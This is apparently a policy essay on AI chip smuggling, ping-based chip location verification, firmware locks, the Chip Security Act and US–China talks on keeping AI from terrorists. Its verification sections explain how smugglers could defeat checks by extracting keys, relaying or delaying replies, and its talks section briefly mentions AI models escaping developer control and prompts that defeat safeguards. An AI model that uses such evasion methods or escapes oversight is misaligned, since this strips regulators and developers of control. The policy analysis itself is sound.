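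BIS's enforcement also focuses on China. In the year to May 2026, the bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled there, although $252 million of this came from one case about chipmaking equipment, not AI chips. Rybicki says anything connected with China is the top priority. BIS's May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries mattered mainly to Chinese groups, since few companies from the other embargoed states run large data centres abroad. The five countries BIS singled out in November do not include India or Turkey, although the largest known shipment of AI chips to Russia went through India.

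The United States does not consistently try to deny China chips. In December 2025 it announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The paper also cites an estimate that America would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing capacity if it sold China no chips. Giving up some of that advantage suggests that officials are weighing export revenue and influence over Chinese buyers against military risk. The rules on such sales are now stricter for Iran and North Korea than for China.

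The difference between the rules' stated and actual targets matters most when the United States seeks cooperation from other governments. Resolution 1540 already requires Malaysia to keep weapons-related materials from terrorists, and Malaysia has little to gain from supplying North Korea. But China is Malaysia's largest trading partner, so Malaysia has much more to lose by helping the United States restrict Chinese companies.

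## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

A manufacturer can work out roughly where an AI chip is by timing the chip's replies to signals sent over the internet. This works only while the chip is online and nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. The timing can show, for example, that a chip is still near Kuala Lumpur, where its buyer promised to keep it, but it can't show who is using the chip. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on chips' locations.

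### Registries, inspections and hidden trackers

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a registry in which owners report every sale or move of their chips. Such a registry does not locate chips by itself, but officials need one to interpret a chip's location, because a chip in Jakarta is suspicious only if it is supposed to be somewhere else.

Without a registry, investigators have to piece together a chip's history from the records of many companies. On 3 December 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing processors. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), they did not get a number. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. BIS could have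 seen those resales in a registry if the sellers had reported them honestly.

Inspectors visiting a data centre could detect dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case by having every server switched on and each chip prove its identity with its key, which a dummy cannot do.

American agents have also hidden location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). They usually put the tracker in the packaging, but in one case in 2024 it was inside the servers. Some trackers were about the size of a smartphone, and people involved in diversion told Reuters they search for them, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. A tracker can lead agents along a smuggling route to the people who run it. But agents have to pick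 the shipment in advance, and a tracker in the packaging is useless once someone throws away the box.

### Timing a chip's replies

Satellite positioning works poorly for chips in data centres. The signals often can't get through the walls, and a user can fake them. Another approach is to infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, but a user can route traffic through another country. Most proposals therefore rely on delay, in a procedure known as ping-based location verification:

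1. The manufacturer stores a private key, which is a secret number, on each chip. It keeps the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature came from that chip.
2. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

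Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the landmark and the chip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

Several landmark servers can locate a chip more precisely than one. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds and a server in Bangkok gets one in 13. The chip is then within 500 kilometres of Singapore and within 1,300 kilometres of Bangkok. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Singapore, which is more than 1,400 kilometres from Bangkok.

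A chip's user can make it seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but making it seem nearer is much harder. The landmark chooses a new random number each time, so the user can't prepare an answer in advance. A relay computer near the landmark would still have to send the number to the chip and wait for the signature.

Radio signals and lasers travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which is faster than light travels through fibre. If a regulator assumed fibre speeds, a state that built its own radio link could make a chip look closer than it really is. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, so a 10-millisecond round trip would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

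That is precise enough to protect chips in Southeast Asia from diversion to China. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. A signed reply to Singapore within 13 milliseconds rules out both, even at the higher speed, and a chip in Kuala Lumpur can reply in about 5. The method is less decisive near a border. North Korea begins some 40 kilometres from central Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would have to receive a reply in under 0.3 milliseconds to rule out North Korea by physics alone. In practice, North Korea's internet traffic passes through China or Russia, so its replies would be much slower.

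### Network delay and false alarms

Cable detours, router queues and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply, and every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. These delays all make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. If a chip replies in 12, 7 and 5 milliseconds, the landmark uses the 5-millisecond reply.

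CSET, the Georgetown research centre, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a timing difference of about a third of a millisecond. The method is too coarse to distinguish between two data centres in the same city, but BIS mostly needs to know which country a chip is in.

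Congestion can make an honest user's chip look as though it has moved. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes combining the signed exchange with an ordinary ping, which could show how congested the network is. The landmark should not simply subtract the measured congestion, because a user could slow down the ping without slowing the signed reply, and the corrected figure would make the chip look nearer than it is.

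Slowing every reply also attracts attention. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a 200-millisecond round trip at fibre speed is consistent with any location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a wide range of possible locations would itself suggest tampering.

The system would be cheap. AI Frontiers cites research that found fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent space on existing servers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that setting up a software-only version and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. That is less than a dollar per chip if spread over a million chips, which each cost tens of thousands of dollars.

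### Protecting the key

The timing proves only that something with the private key is near the landmark. If smugglers copied the key from a chip and stored it on a laptop in Kuala Lumpur, the laptop could answer in 5 milliseconds while the chip was running in Shenzhen, and the registry would show nothing wrong.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia keeps the key on the chip, and that removing it would take highly specialised tools. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might still extract it. They propose identifying a chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, but a working system would have to tell millions of chips apart.

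If every chip has its own key, smugglers need to extract a key from each chip they want to hide. An intelligence service might find that worthwhile for 10,000 chips, but an ordinary reseller would lose much of the profit. Older chips are a more immediate gap. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says its signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so they don't cover the H100.

### Firmware that disables a chip

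All these methods alert officials to a suspicious chip but leave it working. A firmware lock would restrict the chip itself. In one design, the chip would run at full speed only while it holds a valid permit, which the manufacturer might renew every month after a successful location check. If the permit expires, the chip slows down or stops.

A lock would work even if smugglers kept a chip offline, because the chip could not get a new permit. But a software fault or an attack on the permit server could also shut down legitimate data centres. Some foreign governments would prefer Chinese chips because an American company, or the government that regulates it, could switch off their hospitals' computers. AI Frontiers adds that a secure version might require more extensive changes to the chips than a location check.

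Nvidia opposes putting backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. Some critics compare even simple location checks to the Clipper Chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s to give itself access to encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replies that a timing check reveals nothing about the data on a chip or what the customer does with it. This is a good answer for timing checks, but not for firmware locks, which would give an outsider control over the machine.

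Hendrycks and his co-authors included such locks in their plan, but supporters of the Chip Security Act have distanced themselves from the idea. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy organisation affiliated with Hendrycks' Center for AI Safety, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

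### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or ping. In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said an effective method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

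The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result held across the assumptions the researchers varied, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observations of smugglers. For example, a cheap way of extracting keys would reduce the value of pings far more than the value of thorough inspections.

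Feldgoise and his colleagues expect the checks to give BIS leads when chips turn up outside their intended locations, and to make smugglers spend money on defeating them. The added cost should deter some smugglers, but the researchers consider it impossible to know how many. They recommend letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria and adding physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

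Following up on silent chips takes staff that BIS lacks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. If BIS monitored a million chips, and repairs or network faults kept 0.1 per cent of them silent at any given time, 1,000 chips would be silent for innocent reasons. Against that background, 8,000 chips from one buyer going silent together would stand out immediately, but a single missing server would not.

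### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, four days before BIS abandoned the diffusion rule. A bipartisan group of four representatives, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a House version the following week. Under the bill, export-controlled AI chips could not have left the country without a means of verifying their location. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

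In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a physicist by training, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could meet the mandates, though they had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

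Location signals are simple to send, and AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited information on a chip's location. But nobody has tested such a system on millions of chips against smugglers trying to defeat it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version of the bill partly addresses the industry's objection. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and limits the requirement to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site.

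*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises both the bill's deadline and its choice of mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median rate for 2024 and 2025, about 233,000 chips would reach China during a one-year wait. Commerce could act before the deadline, though. A year also looks achievable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could put in place in about that time.

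The criticism of inspections is more serious. The committee's text lists inspections as one of several options and lets Commerce decide which to require. If Commerce required only periodic audits, exporters could comply without any chip reporting its location. Rehman adds that periodic audits need not be random, and that a host who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive.

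By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is very likely to become law. Chow (2026) reported China's objection to the measures in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

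On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool. The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use its results in BIS audits. Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to a company that refused.

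Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed adding the three chip measures to the defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On 5 December, McGuire still described all three as likely to pass by the end of the year, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

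### Chips and nuclear accounts

Nuclear inspectors use a simple sum, which would also work for chips:

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a data centre starts the year with 8,000 chips, receives 2,000, sells 1,000 and has 8,600 at the end, 400 are missing. Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. An inspector can count them exactly, whereas a large plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb. Chips can also be checked remotely every day, while plutonium needs seals, cameras and visits.

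Diverted chips need to be detected faster than diverted plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month, since a state would still have to turn it into a weapon. Diverted chips can be used the day they are plugged in, and a large cluster could finish training a model within weeks. An annual audit would discover the loss long after that.

Chip inspectors also have a weaker legal position than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA enters nuclear sites under agreements with the host states. An American law can bind exporters, but it gives BIS no right to enter a building in Malaysia. Exporters can partly solve this by making access or location checks a condition of sale, as Nvidia now plans to do.

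Unlike plutonium in a sealed vault, a chip in an approved data centre can serve a customer in another country, so tracking its location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. BIS therefore needs its separate rule on remote access.

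### Large and small buyers

Location checks would have helped detect the roughly 8,000 H100s that an Indian company sent to Russia in 2024. Moscow is about 5,000 kilometres from Mumbai, so a landmark server in Mumbai would have waited at least 50 milliseconds for a reply over fibre from a chip in Moscow. If the buyers had kept the chips offline, all 8,000 would have stopped replying within five months. Either result would have given BIS a strong reason to investigate, although H100s cannot produce the signed reports that Nvidia's tool relies on. A North Korean purchase of thousands of newer chips would produce similar evidence, unless the buyers could extract the signing keys.

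Location checks would not catch a terrorist group that rented an eight-chip server, or a front company that bought one and ran it in the approved country, because the chips would be where their owner said they were. If the group moved the server to a forbidden country and kept it offline, BIS would see eight chips that were not responding, among perhaps a thousand others. Even if the server were online, a location accurate to within 32 kilometres would leave BIS about 3,200 square kilometres to search, roughly twice the area of Greater London.

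Investigators could learn more about a small buyer from a registry, although mostly after an attack. If police seized a server, they could look up its chips and question the last registered owner. This would not help if the attacker had used a gaming card, which would probably not be in the registry.

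## Do the United States and China share an interest in keeping AI from terrorists and rogue states?

The United States and China would both suffer if terrorists used AI to spread a deadly virus or attack the banking system, so both have reason to keep dangerous AI from such groups. Their interests overlap much less on Russia, Iran and North Korea, which are adversaries of the United States and partners of China. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The US Treasury Secretary first described the talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but the terms the two governments published in September do not mention that purpose.

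### Why rivals might cooperate

*Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, by Hass and Kyle Chan of the Washington think tank Brookings, sets out the basic case for a shared interest. Chan argues that terrorists and criminals could attack either country, and that the two countries are uniquely placed to act because they develop the most advanced AI. They could act without trusting each other and while still competing. American safeguards also protect Americans less if an attacker can use a Chinese model instead, and the reverse is true for China.

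Some harms would cross borders in any case. Doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19 about three weeks after China reported the outbreak in Wuhan.

The best-known precedent for such cooperation is the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and large stocks of fissile material, often poorly guarded. Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million helping its former enemy transport, store and dismantle the weapons. Later funding paid for fences, detectors and civilian work for weapons scientists. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia. American teams also flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994. At 90 per cent uranium-235, that was enough for about 21 bombs, based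 on the amount the IAEA assumes each bomb needs.

The Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear material, would be hard to repeat with China and AI. Russia needed the money, whereas China can pay to protect its own data centres and is unlikely to let American officials inspect them. Guards can secure fissile material, but nobody can lock up a model whose weights are already public. The programme also depended on good relations. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and stopped most of the remaining joint work on nuclear security after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

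A smaller precedent involves research reactors that China had supplied to Ghana and Nigeria, each of which ran on about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. In 2017 and 2018, American and Chinese specialists worked with the IAEA to convert the reactors to a fuel unsuitable for bombs and return the old fuel to China. China helped to remove a risk that its exports had created, and neither government had to limit its own arsenal. The United States might want similar help with Chinese open-weight models, but China cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

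### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

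MacCarthy and Schonander trace the resumption of talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported during the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May that government officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the global financial system.

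During that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke only of the need to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China had not said what the dialogue would cover, so its account did not contradict Bessent's.

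Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported. Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American text, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one. The table compares them with the two governments' other statements:

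| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments, with no stated scope |
| September: name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| September: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September: new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
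| November: leaders' meeting | Agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi's call to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control |

The two versions use different names mostly because Trump dislikes the term "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but that the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in dates could matter a little more, since a meeting in October would have fit only the American version.

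Both texts describe the dialogue broadly, as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. Neither passage mentions non-state actors or defines an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough to report. The Chinese text is more specific about drugs, describing several recent cases that the two countries' police solved together, with dozens of arrests.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither that account nor the one in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*,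 by Shi and Liu (2026) of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions terrorists or other non-state actors.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later the talks were still to come, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That wording fits a model escaping its developer's control better than a terrorist misusing one, though officials could use the channel for both.

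Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI but did not announce an agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement on the two countries' military use of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on safety, but neither government is known to have published one.

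It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. The leaders discussed AI, but there is no publicly known official account of a separate session or of any discussion there about non-state actors. On 23 November, Brookings held an online discussion about how the two governments were taking the dialogue and the channel forward. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

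Between May and November, the stated American purpose widened from keeping models away from non-state actors to testing, incidents and human control. Terrorism may still come up in private, but the published texts contain no promise about terrorists that a government could hold China to.

### Proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

Researchers from both countries had already suggested what an agreement on non-state actors could contain. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects four essays by members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The dialogue is Track II, meaning its participants are experts who do not speak for their governments.

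In the opening essay, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for releasing AI models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. He wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. The operator of the life-science platform that Anthropic banned similarly turned to a more permissive competitor. Chan later described the guidelines as non-binding, which would make them easier to agree on but also to ignore.

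He also proposes that governments and companies share information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people used, their patterns of behaviour and who they might be. An American company could recognise a method first tried on a Chinese model. But a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is also useful to a government's own hackers, so each side would have reason to withhold the most effective ones.

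The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. The United States lists Hezbollah as a terrorist organisation, but China does not. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorist lists, and China objected strongly. Both governments oppose Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which are on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, so they could start by cooperating against the groups on that list. They could also share information about methods of misuse without naming anyone.

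Chan's third proposal is an emergency hotline. A terrorist group might attack American power companies and leave false evidence pointing to China. Officials could use the hotline to work out who was responsible before either government retaliated. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in 1971, when they promised to notify each other of accidental or unauthorised incidents. In 1985 they clarified that they would also consult about incidents involving terrorists.

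The incident channel agreed in September comes closest to this proposal, but a hotline works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that Washington and Beijing start talking regularly before they face an emergency.

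Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, supports Chan's measures but doubts that they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint of nuclear plants, so inspectors would find them harder to monitor. Diplomats have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

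O'Hanlon sees more promise in screening people who order advanced equipment for making DNA, and in having scientists monitor leading colleagues' work. He thinks such efforts will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist that both can accept, which shows how much he thinks cooperation on AI depends on the wider relationship.

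How much verification matters depends on who bears the harm. Suppose that strict rules on releasing models would cost each country's AI industry $10 billion a year, and that one country's rules would prevent $8 billion of expected damage at home and another $8 billion in the other country:

- If only one government adopts the rules, its country pays $10 billion to avoid $8 billion of damage and loses $2 billion.
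- If both adopt them, each country avoids $16 billion of damage for $10 billion and gains $6 billion.
- If a government lets the other act alone, its country gains $8 billion at no cost.

Both countries would be better off with the rules, but each government would do best if only the other followed them, so each would want proof that the other was complying. If the rules instead prevented $12 billion of damage at home, each government would have reason to adopt them whatever the other did. These figures are invented, but the second case probably fits a contagious virus better than hacking, since China would lose little if criminals used a Chinese model to hack American hospitals.

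This difference also helps explain why Americans disagree about how ambitious the official talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side making concessions. They quote analyst Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard because it is useful at home. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, instead wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could define red lines on issues such as biosecurity and use by non-state actors. Parallel action needs far less trust than negotiated limits, but it will not produce safeguards that mostly benefit the other country.

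### The Chinese conditions

Qi Haotian, a member of the Chinese delegation, agrees with Chan that preventing AI-enabled attacks is in both countries' interest. He sets three conditions for cooperation:

1. It should deal with specific dangers, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or help with designing pathogens, and leave aside political values and models of development.
2. It should proceed in small steps. The countries could begin with similar safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, a few technical exchanges and joint exercises based on imagined scenarios.
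3. It must leave room for economic development, especially in poorer countries. Qi prefers better institutions and technical safeguards to "broad limitations on capability diffusion".

The first two conditions fit the American proposals well. The third conflicts with much of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's nonproliferation plan, which would limit access to chips and ban the release of some models. Qi might accept a narrow rule about virology, because he wants restrictions proportionate to the risk. A worldwide licensing system for chips would be much harder to reconcile with his essay.

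Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese contributor, accepts the term nonproliferation but would not apply the nuclear method to AI. He credits the nuclear regime's success against terrorists to controls on materials, governments' duties towards people on their territory, and the major powers' agreement that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He thinks governments can't rely on material controls for AI, because models, computing power and data are spread across the civilian economy. He would avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and concentrate on the most catastrophic uses.

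He also thinks an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because attackers would move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Zheng wants China and the United States to agree on red lines first and then take them to the United Nations. The Trump administration is unlikely to go that far. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

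Other Chinese scholars share the concern about terrorists but worry about who will write the rules. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several views from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts the spread of cyber and biological attack skills to non-state actors among the most pressing risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants cooperation on cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control, but she rules out China "being folded passively" into risk assessment systems that the United States defines alone. Bessent had proposed something close to this in May, when he said the United States would build its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

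### China's partners

The common interest weakens when the possible user is a government. Bessent's protocol and all four of the Brookings and Tsinghua essays concern non-state actors. Zheng says explicitly that the aim is to limit such actors' access to the most dangerous AI, not to constrain the two countries' development of it. None of the essays proposes that China deny AI to an embargoed state.

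Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants Russia, Britain and France to join the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. He wants China to work with the United States on risks such as terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents.

China opposes the spread of certain weapons to its partners. In the September text, its foreign ministry recorded Trump and Xi's agreement that Iran should "honor its commitment to not developing nuclear weapons". An AI system designed to help Iran build a bomb would be hard to reconcile with that position. But general-purpose models and chips have many other uses, and China has not agreed to help the United States weaken Iran's economy or army. Earlier in 2026, Washington sanctioned three Chinese companies whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces. It also sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered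 companies not to comply, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

China has accepted stricter limits on North Korea. In December 2017 it voted for UN Security Council Resolution 2397, which bans exports to North Korea in two customs categories that include computers and integrated circuits. Selling AI servers to North Korea would therefore break a rule China voted for. China also has practical reasons to limit North Korean hacking. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea, disrupted Chinese universities and petrol stations. But in 2022 China and Russia vetoed further UN sanctions on North Korea.

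Russia is under no comparable UN ban and can veto one, and China rejects the Western sanctions on Russia. The United States therefore has some legal basis for asking China to keep chips from North Korea, a narrower one for asking it to withhold help with an Iranian bomb, and very little for asking it to restrict Russia.

The distinction between terrorists and states also affects what a protocol would cover. North Korea's hackers work for its government, so they fall outside the usual definition of a non-state actor, even when they steal from cryptocurrency exchanges. Hezbollah is a non-state actor, but Iran supports it, and China might not want to treat it as a target. An agreement on non-state actors would therefore be most useful against groups that no government sponsors.

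### Chinese open-weight models

Bessent wanted to keep powerful models such as Mythos, whose developers control access, out of the hands of non-state actors. But many of the best models from Chinese companies, which trail the leading closed models by months, have open weights that anyone can download, including users in Iran and North Korea. An agreement that left out open-weight models would therefore not cover the ones that terrorists can most easily run unobserved.

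China has its own reasons to keep AI from terrorists. Its national AI safety framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in 2025, warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China can require companies that offer AI services to its public to filter their answers, but such filters do little against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Chinese citizens would also be at risk from a virus made abroad with a Chinese model.

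But open models help Chinese companies win users around the world. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure over these models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. Cai warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She objects to broad restrictions, so her argument leaves room for a rule on one dangerous ability.

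The United States is poorly placed to demand such a rule, because it has none itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value", and American companies have since released more of them. China would probably insist that any limit apply equally to American companies such as Meta and Chinese ones such as Moonshot AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that experts from both countries work on making the safeguards in open models more secure. Neither government would have to restrict its companies, and both would benefit from a solution. But nobody knows how to make such safeguards last, and models already in circulation would not have them. A more demanding option is for both countries to test each model for biological skills before release and withhold the weights of any that exceed an agreed level. Bessent's planned exchange on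 testing could prepare for this, although he has not proposed any limit on publication.

### Chip controls and the talks

BIS's latest restrictions on Chinese companies' use of AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes.

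McGuire believes that the United States can tighten chip controls and still cooperate with China on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep the two subjects separate. Bessent has gone further and suggested that the American lead makes cooperation possible. In May, he told CNBC that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead. If he is right, chip controls could help the dialogue by preserving that lead.

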